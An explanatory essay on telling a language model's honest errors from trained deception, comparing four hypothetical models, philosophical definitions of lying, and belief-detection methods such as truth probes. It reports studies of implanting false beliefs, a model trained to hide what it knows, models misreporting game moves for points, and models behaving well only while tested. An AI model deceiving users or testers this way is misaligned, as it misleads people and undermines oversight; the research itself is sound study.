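# Whether training a model on false content differs from training it to deceive

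## How a language model comes to say something false

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and they sometimes tell users things that are untrue. In some cases, the model learned an error from false content in its training text. False content is text that states something untrue, whatever the purpose of whoever supplied it. In other cases, the model was trained to deceive. Such training teaches a model to cause false beliefs in others or to say what it believes to be false, or rewards it for doing so. The difference is like that between a person who is mistaken and a person who lies.

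When researchers say a model believes a claim, they usually mean that it treats the claim as true across many tasks and contexts. This usage leaves open whether models have minds. Whether the distinction between error and deceit applies to a model depends partly on how developers build it, because falsehoods can enter at several stages.

### From documents to an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum thread, and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the prediction closer to what the document contains. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, explains that the model learns facts through this process because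 it predicts poorly without them. For example, to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication.

Throughout, though, the model is trained to predict text, and only indirectly to predict what is true. If most documents on a subject repeat a mistake, the best prediction repeats it too. Documents also describe people who are wrong and people who hide things. In one story that a version of Claude completed, Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes her a lukewarm one. To complete the story, the model needs some representation of what Linda believes, what David knows and what he wants. A model has therefore learned to represent ignorance and concealment in characters before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

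Marks and colleagues call these characters personas, and the assistant is one of them. Developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's part. Post-training, the phase after pre-training, then makes helpful, accurate replies more likely and other replies less likely. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic describes the user as talking "not to the AI itself but to a character". Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is. On a rival view, the underlying network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. The disagreement affects what it means to say that "the model" believes something, because the belief might belong to the character, the network that writes it, or both.

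Operators can also steer the persona without training by using a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that assigns the assistant a role, sets rules or supplies information. A system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect ends with the conversation. The model also tends to identify the prompt as the source of the information in it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false claims into the system prompt of a small open model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a claim, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt.

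Developers can change a model more durably by finetuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. This text can be documents or questions with the assistant's answers. In synthetic document finetuning, another language model writes documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all take a chosen claim for granted. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 such documents to implant a single false fact. Researchers at Anthropic have used both formats on one model, first training it on documents to teach the content, then on a small, varied set of chat transcripts to accustom it to conversation. A false sentence is evidence about its subject in either format, but it is also evidence about the assistant when the assistant says it. Marks and colleagues argue that training on an answer pushes the assistant towards the sort of character that would have given it.

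In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply instead of learning from an example answer, a grader scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its system prompt as its own knowledge, so they gave a reward of 1 when the model acted as if the claim were true and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. Their grader, also a language model, could see only what the model wrote, so a reply that came from belief would have earned the same reward as one that only sounded like it.

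The grader also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. This reasoning often helps explain the answer, but it can also contradict it. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through the sum, concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, and then began its reply with "No". Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Nothing suggests that the model planned to mislead, and it apologised and corrected itself within a few lines.

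Researchers can also examine what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information from one step to the next. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs many plainly true and plainly false statements through the model, records the activations, and fits a small classifier to separate the two groups. The probe then scores whether the model represents a new statement as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used probes of this type on implanted false facts. Sutradhar and Roger instead used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into related words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model was answering. Both methods are indirect. A probe shows that new activations resemble those of the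 true statements used to fit it, but the resemblance may have some other cause.

### One answer from four models

Suppose a user asks four assistants how hot the oven should be for a cake, and all four reply, "Bake it at 450°F." The correct temperature is 350°F. The assistants differ only in how they came to give that answer.

The *document-trained model* learned the figure from finetuning documents: thousands of recipes, textbook pages and trade articles that treated 450°F as correct. It now uses the figure everywhere, including in its own recipes, advice on buying an oven and estimates of a bakery's costs. In a close laboratory counterpart, Slocum and colleagues implanted the same false temperature by synthetic document finetuning, then asked the model for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Baking temperature affects that budget only by changing how long ovens last, yet the model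 reasoned from 450°F. Another model with the same implanted claim still asserted it after nearly 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of reasoning.

The *drilled model* was trained repeatedly on one question and one answer until it gave the answer reliably. Suppose, for simplicity, that its earlier training text contained nothing about baking. The drill fixed a reply without giving the model any view about cakes, so when it is asked about the maintenance budget, it has no temperature to reason from. Real models are trained on many cookbooks and will seldom be this blank. The closest everyday example is perhaps the reflexive "No" to a correct sum, where a habit of answering also seems to have produced the words without a matching view.

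The *concealing model* learned in pre-training that cakes bake at 350°F. Its developer then trained it with a reward of 1 when the user ended up believing 450°F and 0 otherwise. The model still uses the correct figure when that helps, for instance to work out which follow-up question might expose the falsehood.

The *role-playing model* has also learned the correct figure, and it answers 350°F when it has no system prompt. Its system prompt assigns it the role of a cook in a comedy who gets every temperature wrong. Whether its answers in that role mislead the user depends on whether the user knows it is playing a role.

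Marks and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about fiction, in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. Perhaps the author knew better and wanted the character to be wrong, as with the role-playing model. Perhaps the author also believed that water boils at 50°C and passed the error on to the character, much as the document-trained model's Assistant inherits errors from the documents. Or the author may have chosen the number for another reason, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues are explaining mistakes, so they leave out a character who knows the boiling point and lies about it. That character most closely matches the concealing model, and the author of such a scene need not be mistaken about anything.

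If the Assistant is always a character, then all four models are in some sense playing a part, and the role-playing model is playing a part within a part. The word "sincere" may still apply to some of them, because users rely on the ordinary Assistant persona by default and can ask whether its statements agree with the claims it acts on elsewhere. The document-trained model's statements do agree with those claims and the concealing model's do not, whatever one thinks about the underlying network.

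The four models give the same false answer to this input, but their answers diverge on others. Changing the task separates the document-trained model from the drilled one, and removing the system prompt changes only the role-playing model's answer. An observer could use such changes to help tell the models apart. A sceptic might still doubt that the difference matters, since each model is a set of parameters that produces the same sentence for this input, and a user who follows the advice burns the cake in every case. But if talk of belief and deceit correctly predicts where the models diverge, it is useful even to someone who doubts that a model has a mind.

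Telling the models apart is harder than listing how they could differ. Neutral elicitation, which means asking a plain question with no pressure, role or incentive attached, should expose the role-playing model at once. It may not expose the concealing model if the training to hide the temperature also covered plain questions. Sutradhar and Roger accept that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, since a model can be trained to say it believes something. They wanted a model that believed a claim in its prompt as it believes any other fact, and they explicitly distinguished this from a model that role-plays believing it. Rewarding the outward signs of belief raised their main measure of belief, but they say it also made that measure harder to trust. The same problem affects any sign of belief that training has already rewarded, which is a large part of the case for looking at activations as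 well.

### What a developer would do about it

The developer of the document-trained model can fix it by removing the faulty documents or adding correct ones. The developer doesn't need to change how the model treats its users, because the model passed on what it had learned. More cookbooks would not help the concealing model, which already has the right figure. Its developer has to change what training rewards and find out whether the model also conceals information about subjects other than cakes. The drilled model's developer has to search its question-and-answer examples for faulty ones. The role-playing model may need only a notice to the user.

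Marks and colleagues give some theoretical reason to worry that training a model to conceal one thing could make it more dishonest elsewhere. They consider a model that must keep its system prompt confidential. A developer could train it to reply that it doesn't know what the prompt contains, or that it can't reveal it. Both replies protect the secret, but the claim not to know is untruthful, and they predict that training on it would produce a persona more willing to lie in general. They infer this from their account of personas and don't report measuring it in this case.

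Mistaking a false belief for a lie can lead a developer to train a model to deceive. Suppose a developer thinks the document-trained model is lying and penalises it each time it answers 450°F. Training might correct the belief, or it might leave the belief unchanged and teach the model to tell graders 350°F while still using 450°F when it plans a bakery. In the second case, its answers to graders would be more accurate than before, but it would have learned to say what it does not believe.

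Developers already distinguish hallucinations (confident invented errors) from deception in their own testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, gives hallucinations their own chapter. It places deceptive interactions with users under alignment, which concerns whether a model acts as its developer intends. Deception can also hold back a release. Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI scrapped the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

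This also matters to researchers because they sometimes want a model to believe something false. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well during the test and badly after release. One remedy, which Sutradhar and Roger tried to do with fewer resources, is to implant the belief that no test is under way. This works only if the model actually believes the claim, because a model that only acted as though it did would still know about the test and could keep behaving well just while it was being tested.

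## What separates lying, deceiving and being wrong

Dictionaries commonly define lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive. Most philosophers require instead that the speaker believe the statement is false, whether or not it is. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives what it calls the traditional definition, on which a person lies when she makes a statement to another person that she believes to be false and intends that person to believe it. The lie doesn't have to succeed. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework, knowing that she did, she has lied even if Nicole doesn't believe her.

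### The traditional definition, case by case

A statement needs signs with an agreed meaning, such as words, Morse code or a nod. Someone who fakes a limp may deceive people, but he doesn't lie, because he states nothing. Silence can be a lie only if it has an agreed meaning. A California court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury.

Lying differs from being wrong in that a liar believes the statement is false. Suppose George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and the enemy has none. If George believed what he said, he was mistaken, not lying. The document-trained model makes the same kind of mistake when it recommends 450°F.

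On the traditional definition, a person can also lie by saying something true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", set in the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he says Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied by this definition, even though the guards ended up with a true belief. A fact-checker would fault George but not Ibbieta. A model that had learned to tell graders 350°F while still believing the right temperature was 450°F would likewise be lying, even though 350°F is correct.

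A true statement can also deceive. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter. Mary tried to deceive John, but on the traditional definition she did not lie, because she believed what she said. Some philosophers would still call it a lie, which comes close to making lying and deceiving the same thing. A truth probe would score Mary's reply as true, so it would not detect the deception.

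On one view, a speaker can lie only to someone they take to be a person who can understand. Nobody can then lie to a goldfish or a robot, though critics of this condition disagree. A person can still lie to a general audience by publishing a false report, or lie through a machine, as when a customer enters false answers to a bank's questions at a cash machine. On this view, a developer who writes false recipes for a training set and regards the model as a mere program does not lie to the model.

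The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to intend to be believed, so it excludes comedians, novelists and actors. It also excludes the role-playing model, provided the user knows the model is playing a comic role. If the operator hides the role, the user may mistake the joke for advice. People can also deceive with an open joke. For example, a con artist in a cheap bar might say, "Yeah, I am a billionaire. That's why I am in this dive", hoping his target will think he is a billionaire in disguise. Under the traditional definition he is lying, but many philosophers say he isn't, because he never seriously asserts the claim.

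"Intends" needs a working sense for models that is as loose as the one for "believes". One option is that a model intends a result if it adjusts what it says from case to case to bring that result about. The concealing model meets this test when it steers the user away from questions that might expose the falsehood. The drilled model does not, because it gives the same reply whatever the user goes on to believe.

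It also matters what the speaker intends the listener to believe. Suppose a crime boss tells a henchman he suspects of being an informant that there are no informants in his organisation. The boss doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does. The traditional definition does not count this as a lie, so some philosophers have widened it to cover attempts to deceive people about the speaker's own beliefs. Don Fallis argues in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that the traditional definition fails even for lies that do aim to deceive. The wider definition is useful for safety tests, where a model might try to mislead its testers mainly about what it believes, rather than about the subject under discussion.

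### Lies that nobody is supposed to believe

The main dispute about the traditional definition concerns bald-faced lies. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who tells a dean that he didn't cheat in an exam, even though he knows the dean knows he did. The student denies cheating only because the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. Carson also describes a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant, without hoping that anyone in court will believe it. Both seem to be lying, yet neither intends to deceive. If so, lying doesn't require an intention to deceive.

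Anyone who defines lying without an intention to deceive needs another way to tell lies from jokes. Thomas Aquinas, whom Krstić (2021) lists among the supporters of this view, accepted that a lie told in jest is still a lie. Carson's answer is that a liar guarantees the truth of what he says. In *What Is Lying* (2009), Fallis proposed that to lie is to say what you believe to be false when you believe that a norm against doing so is in effect. This definition wrongly counts some irony as lying. When Mark Antony calls Brutus an honourable man, the norm is in effect, but Antony breaks it openly so that the crowd will understand the reverse. Fallis then revised the definition to require that a liar also intend to communicate the false claim.

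Carson's answer also has a difficulty. He accepts that two cynical negotiators who each expect the other to misstate his limits do not guarantee the truth of what they say, and so do not lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning seems to apply to the student and the dean, who also both know that the statement is false.

Those who hold that lying requires an intention to deceive have two main replies. Some argue that bald-faced lies are not real assertions, and therefore not real lies. Jennifer Lackey accepts that they are lies but argues that they are still deceptive, because deception includes concealing information or evidence. She calls separating lying from deception "an unhappy divorce", since deception is the obvious explanation of what is wrong with lying. Fallis (2015) replies that bald-faced lies are not deceptive in any plausible sense. The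 student's case seems to favour Fallis, since the dean already knows what happened. The student at most withholds a confession, and calling that deception stretches the word a long way.

Both camps still require a liar to disbelieve what she says, a condition Viebahn describes as widely accepted in *What does it take to tell a lie?*. The dispute over intent to deceive therefore makes no difference to the document-trained model, which does not lie on either view. It does matter for a model that knows the correct temperature but was rewarded for saying "450°F", regardless of what users came to believe. That model asserts what it believes to be false without intending to change anyone's beliefs, so it could be lying on Carson's or Fallis's view but not on the traditional definition.

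### Deceiving

Deceiving is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed. It also doesn't require a statement or an addressee. Someone can pack a suitcase to make a thief believe they are leaving, or mislead an eavesdropper. Lying and deceiving can therefore each happen without the other. Ibbieta lied to the guards but didn't deceive them about where Gris was, and Mary deceived John, if he drew the wrong conclusion, without lying to him.

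Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by mistake. Suppose Steffi wrongly believes there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow that Steffi has deceived Paul. Many others hold that deceiving has to be intentional, and that she only misled him. On the broader usage, the document-trained model deceives every user it convinces of something false. The narrower usage is more helpful to a developer, who would fix a mistaken model differently from a scheming one.

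*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the narrower usage to machines. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. It deceives another agent about the claim if it intentionally causes the other agent's decision, the other agent has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiving agent does not believe the claim. The drilled model does not believe its answer under this definition, because it would say 450°F whatever it had observed. It still doesn't deceive the user, because it does not intend to cause the user's decision.

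Experimenters need a similar distinction between error and lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) measures a model's hallucination rate as 1 − P(truth), the chance that it fails to give the true answer to a plain question. Its lying rate is 1 − P(truth | lying intent), the same chance when the model has an instruction or incentive to lie. If the model doesn't know the answer, the second measure would count ordinary errors as lies, so experimenters have to establish what the model believes before using this formula.

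### Accounts without belief or intention

Biologists have reason to define deception without mental states, because some fireflies and butterflies mislead predators or prey, but it is hard to credit them with intentions. The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore proposed an account that replaces intention with benefit. As Fallis and Lewis explain it in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, a sender deceives a receiver if its signal misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading it. Requiring a benefit rules out accidents, as requiring intention did in the traditional definition. If misleading signals benefit the sender, selection or learning will reinforce them, so it is no coincidence that they keep appearing.

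Skyrms also gave the account a mathematical form, in which a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. Fallis and Lewis illustrate a problem with this definition using a game about an imaginary species. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, each with probability 1/3, and a male chooses whether to mate on land, on the beach or in the water. Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send a different one. A male who receives the shared signal should give terrestrial and amphibious a probability of 1/2 each. Land and water are then each worth 5 to him on average, and the beach is worth 8, so he chooses the beach. If the female is amphibious, she gets 10 and he gets 8, but if he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10.

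Skyrms's formula classes her signal as deceptive because it raised the probability of a false state, terrestrial, from 1/3 to 1/2, and she gained at the male's expense. But the signal amounts to "I am either terrestrial or amphibious", which is true, and it raised the probability of the true state, amphibious, by the same amount. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the formula counts some signals as misleading when they are not, though they keep the idea that deception involves a misleading signal that benefits its sender. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects more broadly that accounts of this type also class some perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive.

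Even with a better formula, a signalling account can class a sincere speaker as a deceiver, because it doesn't depend on what the sender believes. Suppose an oven manufacturer runs the document-trained model and keeps it in service because bakeries that follow its advice wear out their ovens and buy new ones. The model's misleading answers help it survive, much as a butterfly's misleading appearance helps the butterfly. On a signalling account the model is therefore deceptive, even though it believes its answers. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a definition of this type, under which a system is deceptive if its signals lead people to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, whatever its intentions.

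*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey with the same main title, defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in other people "as a means" to something other than telling the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. One example in the survey is Meta's CICERO, a program for the strategy game *Diplomacy*, which agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea and then promised England to defend it. Another is language models that repeat common misconceptions from human writing, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis.

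CICERO would count as deceptive on most definitions, but the claim that cracking knuckles causes arthritis looks like an ordinary mistake. Whether it counts as deception depends on the words "as a means" in Park and colleagues' definition. A model trained to imitate text does not need its readers to be wrong about arthritis, so their false belief is a by-product. In an appendix, however, Park and colleagues require only that the false beliefs be systematically related to some outcome involved in the system's training or functioning. On that looser reading, the model trained on false documents is deceptive too, because it learned to predict those documents and now repeats their error to user after user.

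Park and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that systems can spread falsehoods and undermine trust whether or not they have beliefs. To manage risk, they would ask whether a pattern of behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. The test is reasonable, but the knuckle example seems to fail it, since most people would call a person who repeated the claim misinformed. The survey's better evidence is a finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that models give more of these inaccurate answers to users who seem less educated. A person who did this would look much more like a deceiver, although a model might have picked up the habit by imitating how people write for different readers.

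Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, define deception more narrowly, still without requiring intention. They call an output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the system, in its training data or its context, and if misleading the recipient would help the system carry out its instructions. They had 18 models choose a move in a two-player game and then write the other player a message about it. Every model misreported its move in at least some conditions, and models generally did so more when it could win them points. These misreports are unlikely to be errors, because each model's move was in its context.

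Whether correct information was available is a less reliable test of deception when that information comes from training. The document-trained model probably saw many correct recipes in pre-training, before the false documents changed what it treats as true. The correct figure was in its training data, but the model no longer believes it. Only the further requirement that misleading must serve the instructions keeps its honest error from counting as deception.

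*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the listener instead. Its measure, belief misalignment, is the distance between the facts and what a listener believes after each message. In one dialogue, a seller who knows that a house is small describes it to a buyer as spacious. Belief misalignment matched human judgments of deception more closely than the other measures tested, perhaps because the speakers knew the facts and so had little room for honest error. The simulated listener treats any stated fact as almost certainly true, so it would end up equally far from the truth after hearing 450°F from the document-trained, drilled or concealing model. This correctly measures the harm to the user but doesn't help a developer decide what to repair.

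### Speakers who don't care what is true

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who says whatever suits his purpose without checking whether it is true, so he may be right by luck. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it. Frankfurt's bullshitter isn't sincere, but the traditional definition of lying doesn't cover him either, because he doesn't believe that his statement is false.

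Some philosophers define lying or deception broadly enough to include speakers who don't know whether their claims are true. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael deceives Gertrude under Carson's revised definition, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. Seana Shiffrin holds that people who are agnostic about a claim and assert it without qualification are lying.

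Of the four models, the drilled model is most like Michael, because it recommends a temperature without having any view about temperatures. But Michael also wants to convince Gertrude, while the drilled model has no such aim, so its indifference is only the lack of a view.

Pre-training rewards language models only for predicting text, but this does not establish that the trained models are all indifferent to truth, as a critic could argue. The document-trained model uses 450°F to estimate a bakery's costs, and the concealing model has to retain 350°F in order to hide it. A speaker that was really indifferent to truth would have no reason to do either. Park and colleagues' test asks whether a system pursues some outcome other than truth, and in this respect it is closer to Frankfurt's idea than to the traditional idea of lying.

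### The sincere messenger

A person can deceive someone through a speaker who isn't lying. Suppose a landlord who knows that his roof leaks tells a new letting agent that it doesn't, expecting her to pass this on. The agent believes him and assures a tenant that the roof is sound. She has not lied, and on the narrower usage of "deceive" she has only misled the tenant. The landlord lied to the agent. He also deceived the tenant, though he never spoke to her, because he intentionally caused her to believe something he knew to be false.

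It is less clear whether he also lied to the tenant. The addressee condition suggests he didn't, unless the agent was only carrying his message, as a cash machine carries a customer's answers to the bank. Under American criminal law, a person who has an "innocent agent or instrumentality" carry out an essential part of an offence is guilty as a principal, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2011).

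A developer who wants users to burn their cakes could use a document-trained model as the landlord uses the agent. The developer writes thousands of false recipes, and the model comes to believe them and passes the figure on in good faith. The model then misleads the users, but it is the developer who deceives them. The model is arguably a victim too, because the traditional definition of deceiving applies to anything that can have beliefs, possibly including dogs and infants. If a model's beliefs count, the developer has deceived the model without lying to it. A researcher who implants a false fact for a laboratory test does the same to the model, but no user is deceived if none ever talks to it.

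On one account of deception that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, a deceiver has to bring about the evidence that misleads the victim. Someone who writes a book arguing that there are vampires in England deceives a reader who is convinced by it, but someone who merely gets the reader to open another person's book does not. A developer who trains a model on false recipes meets this condition even if they only collected the recipes from the web. The users never read the recipes. Their evidence is the assistant's answer, which the developer brought about by training the model.

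Whether the developer also lied to the users depends on whether the assistant's answer counts as the developer's own statement. A company can make an assertion through a spokesperson who believes the press release, and a developer that presents its assistant as the voice of the company would be in much the same position. If users treat the assistant as an independent source, the developer has deceived them but hasn't lied, because it made no statement to them.

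The developer of the concealing model also deceives users, but does so through a model that contains the correct information. Questions or probes that uncover this information could expose the deception. In the document-trained model they would find only an honest mistake, because only the developer is deceiving anyone. An investigator would need to look for evidence of that deception in the training data and in the developer's reasons for choosing it.

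### The four models under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to the answer "Bake it at 450°F", using the working senses of "believe" and "intend". The user is assumed to know that the role-playing model is playing a comic part, and to take the answer at face value in every other case.

| Definition | Document-trained model | Drilled model | Concealing model | Role-playing model |
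|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional lying: states what it believes to be false, intending the user to believe it | No: it believes the figure | No: it has no view about the figure | Yes | No: it doesn't intend the user to believe it |
| Lying without an intention to deceive: asserts what it believes to be false | No | No, unless lacking a belief is enough | Yes | No: it is performing, not asserting |
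| Traditional deceiving: intentionally causes a belief it knows or believes to be false | No: it misleads by mistake | No: it misleads without any aim | Yes | No |
| Signalling account: benefits from misleading the user | Only if misleading users helps to keep it in service | Only if misleading users helps to keep it in service | Yes: misleading users earned its reward | No: the user is not misled |
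| Systematic inducement: regularly causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth | Yes on the looser reading of "as a means" | Yes on the looser reading of "as a means" | Yes | No |
| Indifference to truth | No: it relies on the figure elsewhere | Closest match | No: it keeps track of the truth in order to hide it | No: it gives the correct figure outside the role |

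## What it takes for a model to believe a claim

Nearly every entry in that table depends on what the model believes. Researchers test belief in several ways, which can give different results for the same model.

Economists can find out how confident a person is in a claim by paying them to report it accurately. Suppose the person announces a probability x and receives $1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false. Someone who thinks the claim is 80% likely expects 84 cents from announcing 0.8 but only 80 cents from announcing 1. Announcing their real confidence always gives them the highest expected payment. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that this method fails for language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They also thought that models did too little besides produce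 text for anyone to infer stable beliefs from behaviour alone. Researchers now have more behaviour to examine, because models that work as agents write code and use tools.

### Evidence from what a model does

The simplest test of whether a model believes a claim is whether it consistently acts in accordance with it. One steady answer is not enough, since the drilled model repeats 450°F but does nothing else with the figure. Slocum and colleagues made the test more demanding by measuring how deep a belief goes. They check whether the model uses the claim when reasoning about distantly related questions, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents things it knows.

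To test distant reasoning, the researchers set tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. For the cake temperature, these included writing code for a smart oven and describing safety rules in a commercial bakery. A second language model judged whether each response fitted 450°F or 350°F better. The researchers left out ambiguous responses, so the score shows how the clear responses split between the two temperatures, but not how often the model gave a clear response.

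To test resistance to challenge, the researchers told the model that its finetuning had taught it something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the model to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. These tests can't settle whether the model believes the claim, because assistants sometimes abandon correct answers to please a user, and a model determined to deceive would also keep defending the claim.

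In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead define a model's default belief as what the default helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times with random sampling on, so that an unsettled answer would vary. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist says that film-makers staged the Moon landing, they count the statement as a lie, because the default assistant says otherwise. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user reads the same falsehood whatever caused it. Their definition allows for false default beliefs, but in their experiment they discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so they would have dropped the document-trained model's answer about cakes.

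A model's chain of thought can also reveal a belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, the model stated in its reasoning that the user was female, then denied knowing in its reply. The researchers kept only the conversations in which the reasoning clearly contained the belief. But they had also trained the model on such reasoning, so it might have been just another learned output. They therefore tested the model on new tasks that depended on the user's gender without asking about it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The model usually chose the feminine form.

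Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this work. Showing that a model secretly believes something already means detecting a lie, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that leave a trace somewhere. A detector that does well on those cases may still miss lies that leave no trace.

### Belief relative to a context

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition. Bel_M(s | C) means "model M believes statement s in context C", where the context is everything that comes before the model's final reply, including its reasoning. A reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts a statement s while Bel_M(¬s | C) holds, meaning that the model believes "not s". The statement need not be false, so Ibbieta's accidentally correct answer about the cemetery would qualify.

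Any one of three conditions is enough for Bel_M(s | C):

- *Contextual evidence:* C contains clear evidence for s, such as a result from a search tool that states it.
- *Neutral elicitation:* C contains a pressure or incentive P that the model's training would lead one to expect to push it towards ¬s. The smallest change that removes P turns C into C̃, which contains no competing incentive. The model says ¬s in C but says s with high probability in C̃.
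- *Training-instilled belief:* the model achieves low loss on a body of training text, meaning that it predicts the text well, and it could not have done so without internalising s as true.

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied neutral elicitation to multiple-choice exam questions. They kept a question only if the model chose the same letter in ten out of ten attempts, then added a hint that pointed to another letter. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as contrary to its belief. But the hint mentioned an answer key, which is evidence as well as pressure, so perhaps some of the switches were sincere changes of mind, as a student's might be.

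The three conditions can also conflict. Suppose a user shows the document-trained model a recipe that says 350°F. Under the contextual condition, the model now believes 350°F is correct. But in Slocum and colleagues' study, models with implanted beliefs often defended those beliefs when a second model pointed out contradictions. If the document-trained model dismissed the recipe and repeated 450°F, the contextual condition would classify a sincere answer as a knowing falsehood. The condition works better when a model misreports something it has no reason to doubt, such as the output of its own search.

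Training history alone doesn't establish that a model believes a claim. The drilled model could achieve low loss by learning a single reply, so its history gives no reason to attribute a belief to it. The document-trained model read correct cookbooks first and false ones later, and its history doesn't show which figure it retained. A model can also predict documents that assume 450°F without believing the figure, by learning what such documents contain, just as it can continue a story in which water boils at 50°C. Low loss is therefore evidence of belief only if other evidence rules out this possibility.

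### How a truth probe works

A truth probe reads a model's activations instead of its answers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, describes the usual five-step procedure.

1. The researcher collects statements whose truth is beyond dispute, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
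2. The model reads each statement, and the researcher records the activations at one layer for the last word. Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the last word is the first place where the activations can reflect the whole statement.
3. The researcher fits the probe. In a common version, the probe multiplies each number in the list of activations h by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total z into a score between 0 and 1. In symbols, z = w · h + b and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The language model itself doesn't change.
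4. The researcher checks the probe on a subject it has not met, for example by fitting it on animals, companies and chemical elements and testing it on cities.
5. To read the model's view of a new statement, the researcher records the activations for that statement and computes p.

If h has only two activations, (2, 1), and the probe has weights of (1.5, −1) and a constant of −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. This gives a score of about 0.82, so the probe would class the statement as true. In Llama 3.3 70B, which several of these studies use, h contains 8,192 numbers.

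The probe's score of 0.82 doesn't mean the model is 82% confident. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. He buys shares based on his own predictions, and a model may similarly not act on what a probe extracts.

Slocum and colleagues fitted a standard probe to 200 general-knowledge statements, then gave it pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the correct answer. They counted the implanted belief as present only if the probe scored the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

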